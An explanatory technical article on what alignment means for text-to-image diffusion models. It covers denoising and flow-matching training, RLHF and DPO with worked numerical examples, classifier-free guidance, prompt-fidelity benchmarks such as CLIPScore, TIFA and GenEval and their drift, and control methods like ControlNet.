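# Alignment of text-to-image diffusion models: what the term means and how it differs from language-model alignment

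## How image models generate and how language models are aligned

A text-to-image diffusion model generates a picture from a written prompt. It starts from random noise and removes noise in many small steps until an image remains. The result can be an excellent picture without matching the prompt. For example, a user might type "three red cups on a wooden table" and get a convincing picture of two red cups on a wooden table. Many papers use "alignment" to mean the match between text and image, while others use the word much more broadly.

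A missing cup is a mild failure. The same kind of model can also produce an explicit image, draw nearly every "doctor" as a man, or give a user no way to specify a particular pose. Research on these failures has four objectives. Prompt fidelity is how fully a picture shows the objects, counts, colours and relations the prompt asks for. Safety is the absence of harmful content. Fairness concerns who appears in the pictures and how the model portrays them. Controllability is how far a user can determine the picture, through the prompt or extra inputs such as a sketch or a reference image. All four differ from image quality, which is how realistic and well made a picture looks, regardless of the prompt.

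In *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) attribute wrong counts and colours, explicit content and stereotypes to the way developers train diffusion models. The training uses broad internet data and an objective that tracks how likely an image is rather than how well it serves people.

### From noise to picture

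Diffusion models date from 2015, but Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe on which later image generators build. It has a fixed half and a learned half. The fixed half ruins images. It takes a clean training image $x_0$ and mixes in random noise, a little more at each step $t$, until only noise remains. The noisy image at any step has a simple formula:

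$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise of the same size as the image, and $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. With their schedule, the weight on the original image, $\sqrt{a_t}$, is about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1,000, when almost nothing of the original is left.

The learned half is a neural network, the denoiser, which receives a noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. Its training loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction:

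$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser and $\theta$ is its weights. Each training update picks a random image, a random step and some random noise, combines them using the first formula, compares the denoiser's prediction with the noise that was added, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Because the first formula gives the noisy image at any step directly, training doesn't have to run through the whole sequence.

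The denoiser cannot predict the noise exactly, because many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one. Squared error is lowest when the prediction is the average over those possibilities, weighted by how probable each is in the training data. That average shows little more than a rough layout when the input is nearly all noise, and only fine texture remains to be determined once the input is nearly clean. The number of cups on a table is part of the layout, so the early steps of generation probably do the most to determine it.

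To generate a picture, the program starts with an image of pure noise and runs the process backwards. At each step it subtracts a scaled version of the predicted noise and then, except at the last step, adds a small amount of fresh noise. Both the starting noise and the fresh noise are random, so the same prompt gives a different picture on every run.

The model of Ho and colleagues took no prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) added a general way to supply one. A neural network called a text encoder converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors. Inside the denoiser, a mechanism called cross-attention compares each location in the developing image with each vector and feeds in a weighted mix of the vectors, so the region where a cup is forming can draw on the part of the prompt that mentions red cups. The denoiser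 takes the prompt $c$ as an extra input, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$, and the loss is otherwise unchanged.

Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the denoiser. A common alternative is to use pretrained text encoders and keep them frozen. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) did this for Stable Diffusion 3, an image model from Stability AI, in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. The choice affects prompt fidelity because the denoiser cannot recover what the encoder drops. Esser and colleagues note that a single summary vector for the whole prompt keeps only coarse information, so their network also receives the full sequence of vectors. In their network, the text and image representations update each other, whereas the earlier design kept the text representation fixed and used it only to update the image representation.

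Rombach and colleagues also reduced the computation that diffusion requires. Training a strong diffusion model directly on pixels took between 150 and 1,000 days on a single GPU of the time, and producing 50,000 samples took about five days. Most of the information in a digital image describes detail that nobody perceives, so they first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and a decoder restores the image from it. Diffusion then takes place entirely in the compressed space, which is why the method is called "latent diffusion". If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid, with one sixty-fourth as many positions to process at every step. The decoder runs only once, at the end, to turn the finished latent into an image.

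Many newer systems replace noise prediction with flow matching, which Lipman, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022). In the form that Esser and colleagues used, a straight line joins each training image $x_0$ to a noise sample $\epsilon$, $z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and the network learns the velocity along that line, $\epsilon - x_0$. Generation starts at the noise end and follows the learned velocity back to an image by solving an ordinary differential equation, usually without adding fresh noise. A perfectly straight path would need only one step, but the learned velocity is an average over many crossing lines, and real systems still take dozens of steps. The model in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026), for example, takes 50. When Esser and colleagues compared 61 training formulations,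 plain flow matching ranked behind noise prediction. It ranked first only when they trained more often on the middle of the line, where the velocity is hardest to predict. The two methods are closely related, since a change of variables turns a velocity prediction into a noise prediction, and Lipman and colleagues recover the diffusion process as a special case of their method. *ConceptAttention* (2025) refers to both as diffusion models "for convenience".

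### Why the loss rewards resemblance alone

The loss is computed from a training image, its caption, and noise. It has no term for whether the picture shows the right number of objects, whether it would upset someone, or whether anyone would like it. Ho and colleagues derived the loss from a bound on the likelihood of the training data, which is the probability the model assigns to its training images. Reducing the loss therefore moves the model's output distribution towards the distribution of captioned images in the training set. Flow matching has the same target. Lipman and colleagues show that, at the optimum, the flow generates a distribution that closely approximates the data distribution.

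Suppose that one in ten web photographs captioned "three red cups" shows only two, because the third is out of frame or the caption is careless. A model that fitted the data perfectly would draw two cups one time in ten for that caption and still have the lowest possible loss. An imperfect model has a further problem, because the squared error adds up over all positions in the image. The effect of a missing cup on the loss therefore depends on the area it covers, not on how much the user cares about it, and a table with slightly wrong grain can add as much to the loss.

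The same reasoning applies to the other objectives. Training treats an explicit photograph the same way as a landscape. If nine in ten pictures captioned "a doctor" show men, a model that fits the data perfectly will draw men nine times in ten when given that caption. And because captions are the only instructions the model sees in training, it learns to follow the kinds of details they mention, which seldom include something as specific as the exact angle of an elbow.

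Developers can change what the model learns to resemble by choosing and filtering the training data. They also choose how much each noise level counts in the loss. The simple loss above drops a set of weights that the strict likelihood bound requires, and so puts less emphasis on removing the last traces of noise. On a standard set of small images, Ho and colleagues found that this improved FID from 13.51 to 3.17, while the likelihood got very slightly worse. FID measures the statistical distance between generated and real images, and lower is better. The loss therefore already leans towards images that look good, though FID also judges this by closeness to a collection of real images.

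### The same gap in language models

Developers of language models faced another form of this problem, and their solution became the template for work on images. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in a later revision of their survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, counted papers on Google Scholar in January 2026 and found that 93.5% of alignment studies still dealt with language models and 6.5% with diffusion models.

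A language model is first pre-trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is low when it gives high probability to the token that actually came next. As with images, success means resemblance to the data. On a web page, a question may well be followed by five more questions, so a model that continues the text faithfully may not answer it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call the pre-training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

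*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that applies equally well to image models. A language model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but it should not state it as fact in half of its answers. A likelihood-based loss cannot distinguish behaviour in the data that the model should copy from behaviour it should only know about.

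Ouyang and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters, to act on the user's intention. They took that intention to include both explicit instructions and unspoken expectations, such as that an answer be true. They borrowed a more concrete standard from Askell and colleagues (2021), that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpful means it helps users solve their task; honest means it does not fabricate or mislead; and harmless means it does no physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment.

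Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness were all hard to measure. The researchers judged helpfulness by the preferences of paid raters, who had not written most of the prompts and could misread what the user wanted. Measuring honesty would require comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, which nobody could observe, so the researchers checked whether the statements were true. For harmlessness, they first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but the answer depended too much on guesses about how someone would use it, so they switched to asking about specific features such as sexual or violent content. The aims also conflict when a user asks for something harmful. The researchers put helpfulness first in training but told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

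### Learning a reward from comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the language model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was an efficient way to collect them.

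Turning comparisons into a score takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each output $x$ has, for a given prompt $c$, a hidden reward $r(c,x)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one output to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(x_1 \text{ preferred to } x_2) = \sigma\big(r(c,x_1) - r(c,x_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

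When two pictures have equal rewards, the model predicts that people choose each one half the time. If the correct picture, with three cups, has reward 1 and a picture with two cups has reward 0, the model predicts that people choose the correct one about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 raises this to 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, so only differences in reward between outputs for the same prompt are meaningful.

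A reward model is a neural network that learns these scores. Training raises the score of the preferred output, $x^w$, relative to the rejected one, $x^l$, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l))$ over all the comparisons.

This strong assumption gives every output a single reward for all people, so the model cannot distinguish two groups with opposite tastes from one group whose choices are inconsistent. The raters in the study by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they had been trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of new raters with 69.6%. This is good evidence that the scores carried over to other contractors from the same vendors. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to "human values"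 at large.

### Reward with a penalty for drifting

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the language model to score as highly as possible. Done without restraint this goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on outputs like those it has seen. RLHF therefore keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charges the trained model for moving away from it:

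$$\max_{p}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x|c)}\big[r(c,x)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x|c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's outputs. The second is the KL penalty, which is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over the trained model's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty keeps outputs in the region where the reward model is accurate and also preserves variety, since without it the model could settle on one high-scoring answer and repeat it.

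This objective has an exact solution. If one defines

$$p^*(x|c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(c,x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(c)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1, then a line of algebra turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(c) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first part does not depend on the trained model, and the divergence is never below zero and equals zero only when $p = p^*$. So the best possible model is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

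Suppose 20% of the reference model's pictures correctly show three cups, a correct picture earns reward 1 and any other picture 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Each correct picture is weighted by $e^{1/0.5} = e^2 \approx 7.39$, and each incorrect one by $e^0 = 1$. The total weight is then $0.2 \times 7.39 = 1.48$ for correct pictures and $0.8$ for incorrect ones, so the share of correct pictures rises from 20% to $1.48/(1.48+0.8)$, or about 65%.

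It may seem odd that the optimum stops at 65% when correct pictures are plainly better. The reason is the penalty. A model that always drew three cups would earn an average reward of 1 and pay $0.5 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.80$ for the drift, which leaves 0.20, about what the untouched reference model gets for doing nothing. The compromise at 65% nets 0.41. How far the training goes depends on the price and on where the reference model started:

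| $\beta$ | Correct share after training, from 20% | Correct share after training, from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 6.9% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 36% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

The results in the right-hand column are discouraging. Preference training of this kind raises the probability of things the model already does, so if the reference model almost never draws three cups, a moderate $\beta$ leaves the result poor. A low $\beta$ fixes that, but it also magnifies every other difference in reward. Suppose one picture's reward is 0.2 higher than another's for no good reason, perhaps because the reward model favours saturated colour. At $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the first picture's probability relative to the second by about seven, compared with only 1.5 at $\beta = 0.5$. Outputs with equal reward keep their relative proportions whatever $\beta$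 is, so at the exact optimum, a reward that checked only the number of cups would preserve the variety among correct pictures. Real training only approximates the optimum, and real reward models never measure only the number of cups.

The approach worked well for GPT-3 by the standards of 2022. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter model trained this way, InstructGPT, to the original in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized original. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. Toxic output fell by about a quarter when the prompt asked the model to be respectful. Training on a general preference for better answers did not significantly improve results on two tests of social bias, which is relevant to fairness in image models.

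### Dropping the reward model

RLHF is laborious. It needs a separate reward model, and the language model has to keep producing fresh outputs for scoring while it trains. Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula for the optimum allows a shortcut, direct preference optimization or DPO. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)} + \beta\log Z(c).$$

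The reward of an output, in other words, is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the optimal model makes it, plus a constant. $Z(c)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels. Putting the trained model $p_\theta$ in the place of $p^*$ leaves a loss that needs nothing except the preference pairs and the two models:

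$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w|c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l|c)}\right)\right]$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, both ratios are 1, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.5 and, after some updates, the preferred output is 1.5 times as probable as it was and the rejected output is half as probable. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then $0.5 \times \ln 3 \approx 0.55$, the implied chance that a person chooses the preferred output is 63%, and the loss has fallen to 0.46. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly produce the largest updates. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The KL penalty acts through the reference model in the denominators rather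 than through a separate term, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat RLHF at controlling the sentiment of generated text and matched or improved on it in summarisation and simple dialogue. However, DPO in this form learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, which includes no judgments of what the model produces as training changes it. Liu and colleagues list overfitting to that set and sensitivity to settings such as $\beta$ among its known weaknesses.

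These formulas don't require $x$ to be text, and Liu and colleagues write them once, with $c$ for a prompt and $x$ for a text or image response. The terms are harder to compute for images. A language model gives the exact probability of a whole answer as the product of its token probabilities, and DPO needs that probability. A denoiser predicts noise, and its predictions readily give only a bound on an image's probability, so the versions of DPO developed for denoisers from 2023 onwards had to work around this. Reinforcement learning has a different problem, which Lamba and colleagues describe as credit assignment. The reward arrives only after all the denoising steps, when the picture is complete, so it doesn't identify which steps caused the third cup to be missing.

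## 2021 to 2023: making the picture match the prompt

In its simplest sense, "alignment" for an image model means that the picture matches the prompt. Paying people to check every picture is slow and expensive, so researchers used CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, to measure the match automatically.

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a single vector. Its training data was 400 million images with captions from the web. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of an image and its own caption, and lowers it for an image and a caption from elsewhere. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this similarity into a score for a text $c$ and an image $x$:

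$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,x) = 2.5\,\max\big(\cos(E_{\text{text}}(c),\,E_{\text{image}}(x)),\,0\big)$$

Here $E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{image}}$ are the two networks. The cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4 in practice, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1.

Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to judge captions written for existing photographs, and researchers later used it to judge images generated from prompts. It worked well for captions. On one set of expert ratings, its rank correlation with human judgment was 0.51, compared with 0.45 for SPICE, an established measure that needs human-written captions for comparison. When one noun in a caption was replaced with a wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score 87% of the time. Both tests mostly involve naming the right things, which is the easy part of matching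 a picture to a prompt.

Papers usually reported FID as well. Researchers compute it by running generated and real images through an image classifier and comparing the mean and spread of the classifier's internal features. Blurry pictures and a lack of variety both make FID worse, but the calculation doesn't use the prompt. If a model swapped the images for two prompts, returning a landscape when asked for cups, FID would stay the same. CLIPScore does use the prompt but doesn't measure variety, so a model that returned the same good picture every time it was asked for three red cups would not score any lower.

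### Guidance and its cost in variety

The most widely used way to improve prompt fidelity requires no measure of it at all. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one denoiser to work both with and without a prompt, by blanking out the prompt at random for some training images (10% or 20% worked best). During generation the denoiser runs twice at each step, and the program exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

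$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big]$$

The number $w$ is the guidance strength, and $w=0$ gives back the ordinary prediction. (Many later papers quote $1+w$ instead.)

Suppose a model that works directly on pixels is drawing a red cup, and the green in each pixel is measured from −1 (none) to 1 (full). At a step where $a_t = 0.5$, one of the cup's pixels has a noisy green value $x_t$ of 0.5. The denoiser predicts noise of 0.10 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. Solving the noising formula for the clean value gives $x_0 = (x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon)/\sqrt{a_t}$, which is 0.61 without the prompt and 0.41 with it. At $w=3$ the guided noise is $0.30 + 3\times 0.20 = 0.90$, and the clean value falls to −0.19, making the pixel much redder than either prediction implied. At $w=7.5$ the clean value is −1.09, which is off the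 scale. Overshooting like this would explain why Ho and Salimans saw saturated colours in strongly guided pictures.

They measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with class labels such as "malamute" in place of written prompts. Alongside FID they reported the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier can confidently recognise what each picture shows and the pictures cover many classes. For 128 by 128 pixel images and 256 steps, the results were:

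| Guidance strength $w$ | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improved both numbers. More guidance made the pictures easier to recognise but moved them further from the real distribution, and Ho and Salimans could see that they were less varied. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found the same trade-off in Stable Diffusion v1.4, an early public text-to-image model, where raising the guidance weight from 3.5 to 7.5 lowered two measures of variety. Ho and Salimans also warned that this loss of variety could do harm in applications where some kinds of data are already underrepresented.

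The mathematics explains both the benefit and the cost. If the two predictions were exact, guidance at each noise level would follow the slope of this distribution:

$$\tilde p(x|c) \;\propto\; p(x|c)\,p(c|x)^w, \qquad p(c|x) \propto \frac{p(x|c)}{p(x)}$$

The factor $p(c|x)$ is the probability that a classifier would assign to the prompt given the picture. In the earlier example, one in ten photographs captioned "three red cups" shows only two. If pictures of two cups are three times as common as pictures of three in the training data as a whole, the odds of three cups against two are 9 to 1 with the caption and 1 to 3 without it, a ratio of 27. At $w=1$, guidance multiplies the 9 to 1 odds by 27, giving 243 to 1, and the share of two-cup pictures falls from 10% to 0.4%. So guidance can make a model more faithful to captions than its training data was. But it also shifts the model towards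 the pictures most typical of a caption. Three cups in full view on a plain table are easier to recognise than three cups half hidden by a teapot, so pictures of half-hidden cups become rarer although they are equally correct.

This has the same form as the best possible model under a KL penalty, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\exp(r(c,x)/\beta)$, with reward $\log p(c|x)$ and $\beta = 1/w$. Strong guidance therefore corresponds to a weak penalty for drifting. But only the formulas match, because RLHF rewards finished outputs while guidance acts on unfinished pictures. Suppose $w=2$ and a noisy image could still turn into a picture with $p(c|x)=0.9$ or one with $p(c|x)=0.1$, each equally likely without the prompt. Guidance uses the average, 0.5, and gives the noisy image a weight of $0.5^2 = 0.25$. It would give the same weight to a noisy image that was certain to end at 0.5. With the prompt, the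 first noisy image has a 90% chance of becoming the better picture, so the exact optimum would give it a weight of $0.9\times0.9^2 + 0.1\times0.1^2 = 0.73$. Guided pictures therefore don't follow the KL-penalised distribution, even with a perfect denoiser.

With a real denoiser, there may be no classifier behind the formula, because, as Ho and Salimans point out, the difference between two neural network outputs is in general not the gradient of any classifier. The reward comes entirely from the captions in the training data, so it contains no human judgment about which pictures are better. RLHF needs a lot of extra computation once, during training, while guidance doubles the computation at every step for every picture.

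### Why CLIPScore cannot count

During training, CLIP has to match a photograph of cups with its caption and rule out captions about dogs, beaches and weddings, and the nouns are nearly always enough to do this. The captions compared in training seldom differ only in a number, or in which of two objects is red, so training does little to make the networks encode such details.

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIP's text encoder as a "bag of words" that confuses "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". The paper reports results on Winoground, a test of this kind of distinction in which each item has two pictures and two captions. A scorer passes an item only if it matches both pictures to the right captions and both captions to the right pictures. People pass 85.5% of items, random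 guessing passes 16.7%, and CLIPScore passed 7.8%. Three scorers that other researchers had trained on human ratings of generated images also fell below chance, so that training did not solve the problem.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) showed that CLIPScore can hide large differences between image models. Stable Diffusion XL and IF-XL, a rival that worked on pixels, had nearly equal CLIPScores of 36.7 and 36.5. But by the object-detector test described below, IF-XL drew the right number of objects in 66% of pictures and Stable Diffusion XL in only 39%. With its pass mark tuned separately for each task, CLIPScore agreed with human raters on 80% of images overall. It was slightly better than the detector at judging a single object or its colour, but 22 percentage points worse at judging counts.

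### Checking the prompt piece by piece

The alternative is to split the prompt into parts and check each one. In TIFA, by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, the language model GPT-3 lists the elements of a prompt and writes two questions about each. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program discards any question on which the two disagree. Then a visual question answering (VQA) model, which takes an image and a question and returns an answer, answers the rest from the picture. The score is the fraction it gets right:

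$$\text{TIFA}(c,x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer}_i(x) = \text{expected answer}_i\big]$$

TIFA, a benchmark released in 2023, measures how well an image matches its prompt by generating questions from the prompt and checking whether a visual question-answering model answers them correctly from the image. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human judgments, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. The benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, and researchers later used it to check whether safety-tuned models still follow ordinary prompts.

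GenEval uses an object detector to check whether a picture matches its prompt. Its 553 prompts come from templates and cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colour, relative position, and attribute binding, which means giving two objects two different colours. The detector draws a box around each object it finds, and the program counts the boxes and compares their positions. To check a colour, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey and uses CLIP to choose among colour names. A picture passes only if everything is correct. GenEval's results matched human judgements on 83% of images, close to the 88% agreement between pairs of raters.

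Suppose a model given the prompt "a photo of three dogs" draws an attractive photo of two dogs. GenEval detects two dogs instead of three and gives the picture 0. TIFA identifies the elements "photo", "three" and "dogs" and generates two questions about each. If the filter keeps all six questions and the VQA model answers them correctly, the picture fails "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?" but passes the other four, for a score of 4/6, or 0.67. The TIFA score might suit a user who only wanted a picture of some dogs, while the GenEval score would suit someone making a counting exercise for children. A model that gets every prompt two-thirds right would average 0.67 on TIFA and 0 on GenEval.

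T2I-CompBench, also from 2023, covers a wider range of failures and scores them with different methods. As *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive* (2024) describes it, a VQA model checks colours, shapes and textures, and an object detector checks counts and positions. For non-spatial relations, such as who is doing what to whom, the methods include CLIP similarity, which is weakest on these relations. An enlarged version, *T2I-CompBench++* (2023), has 8,000 prompts, although *CompAlign* (2025) objects that most involve no more than two entities.

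Splitting a prompt also goes wrong when its parts depend on one another. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", Lin and colleagues found that one question-writing method produced "is the someone happy?", which makes little sense alone. For their measure, VQAScore, they keep the prompt whole, ask a VQA model whether the figure shows it, and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. For the two dogs, that probability might be 0.3 or 0.6, depending on how confident the model is in its count. On Winoground and a similar test, VQAScore performed two to five times as well as measures such as CLIPScore. Lin and colleagues got their best results from a VQA model in which the question can affect how the network represents the image, whereas CLIP encodes the image independently of the text.

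In 2023 these tests showed large failures. IF-XL, the best model Ghosh and colleagues tested, passed GenEval 61% of the time. No model exceeded 15% on relative position or 35% on attribute binding. Stable Diffusion v2.1 often swapped the colours of two objects, and IF-XL tended to put whichever object the prompt mentioned first on the left. Training Stable Diffusion v1 for longer hardly helped, raising its score from 41% to 43% over five releases, while version 2, which had a different text encoder, reached 51%. Ghosh and colleagues think the encoder may explain the gain, which is consistent with the fact that a denoiser cannot recover information the encoder has dropped. They also scored real photographs that CLIP had retrieved from the web for each prompt. These got 35% overall and 0% on attribute binding. Photographs of, say, a blue cow are hard to find, so a model has to do more than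 imitate its training pictures to pass this task.

### The tests fall behind the models

GenEval scores then rose quickly. *RAISE* (2026) reports 0.94 for a method that needs no extra training and repeatedly revises a picture and checks it against the prompt, but by then the score had become hard to interpret.

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgments of GenEval pictures from eight models and compared them with the automatic scores. The table shows six of the models. "Rewritten" means a language model first expanded the prompt into a longer description, but the raters and the detector still judged the picture against the original prompt.

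| Model | GenEval | Human raters | GenEval, rewritten | Human raters, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's automatic score is within about three points of the human score for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. This error changes the ranking: Qwen-Image scores six points higher than Gemini on GenEval, while human raters score Gemini slightly higher. Papers often claim progress based on gains of two or three points.

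Kamath and colleagues call this "benchmark drift". The detector was trained on COCO, an older collection of photographs in which a dining table usually appears from above with chairs or people around it. Newer models draw tables that look different, and the detector misses them. Four of the eight models also have human scores of 94.8% or higher on rewritten prompts, which leaves little room for improvement.

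Later evidence supports this. *EPIC* (2026) calls GenEval "substantially saturated" and reports that GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that the detector had failed and judged 190 of them correct. This is weaker evidence than the human study, because one model was checking another and nobody re-examined the pictures that had passed. Researchers have nonetheless kept using GenEval. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) still runs it with the original detector. From 2025, developers also used it as a reward in training, where the detector's mistakes can affect what a model learns.

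GenEval 2, the replacement that Kamath and colleagues propose, has 800 prompts with between 3 and 10 "atoms" each, where an atom is an object, attribute, count or relation. An example is "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". According to human raters, the best of the eight models got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. These figures are roughly consistent, because a model that gets each atom right 85.3% of the time, with independent errors, should get about 38% of such prompts completely right. The models had the most trouble with counting, spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing". The raters scored models released up to 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

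GenEval 2 includes a measure called Soft-TIFA. A template turns each atom of the prompt into a question, and a VQA model gives the probability of the right answer. The geometric mean of these probabilities estimates whether the picture matches the whole prompt. For "three pink pigs", a picture of two pink pigs might get 0.95 for the pigs, 0.95 for the pink and 0.1 for the number. The ordinary average is 0.67, but the geometric mean is 0.45, because a single low value lowers it more. Soft-TIFA separated good pictures from bad ones somewhat better than VQAScore did (94.5% against 92.4%, where guessing gives 50%). Its absolute scores are still too high, since it gave Gemini 44.6 on whole prompts where raters gave 31.0.

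Using a VQA model in place of a detector doesn't prevent drift. Kamath and colleagues computed VQAScore with three VQA models from 2024 and 2025, and each matched human judgments less well on pictures from image models released after it. Soft-TIFA held up better, though over only about a year. These measures also fail on some kinds of content regardless of age. In *GenExam* (2025), five experts marked 250 pictures drawn to answer academic exam questions, and neither CLIPScore nor VQAScore captured which ones were correct. *DynEval* (2026) reports that another recent evaluator has trouble with negation and counting, although the paper promotes a competing method. *NegT2IBench* (2026) is a separate benchmark for prompts that say what to leave out, and its makers checked it against human labels for 600 pictures.

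### Control beyond the wording

Some methods give the user more control over the picture by intervening while it is forming. Attend-and-Excite, which Chefer and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the cross-attention maps that record how strongly each region of the image responds to each word. If the prompt is "a cat and a frog" and no region responds strongly to "frog", the finished picture will probably lack one. At each of the earlier steps, the program finds which of the chosen words has the weakest peak response, calculates a small change to the noisy latent that would strengthen it, and makes that change before continuing. The model's weights stay the same. The method works on objects the model can already draw, and it doesn't control where the frog appears.

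For that, a sketch is better than a sentence. ControlNet, from *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), lets a user supply a scribble, an outline, a depth map or a stick figure in the desired pose. It freezes the original denoiser and makes a trainable copy of part of it, which in Stable Diffusion means the 12 encoder blocks and the middle block. The copy receives the extra input $k$, and its output goes back into the frozen network. For a block $F$ with frozen weights $\Theta$ and copied weights $\Theta_c$:

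$$y = F(h;\Theta) + Z_2\big(F(h + Z_1(k);\,\Theta_c)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the block's usual input, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are "zero convolutions", simple layers whose weights all start at zero. At the start of training the second term is therefore zero and the network behaves exactly like the original, as *From Satellite to Street* (2025) explains. These layers can still learn, because the gradient for a weight depends on the signal coming into its layer, and the signal into $Z_2$ is not zero. The first update moves $Z_2$ away from zero, and later updates can then change the copy and $Z_1$ too. The sketch's influence grows gradually, and training on a small dataset does less damage to what the original model learned from a very large one.

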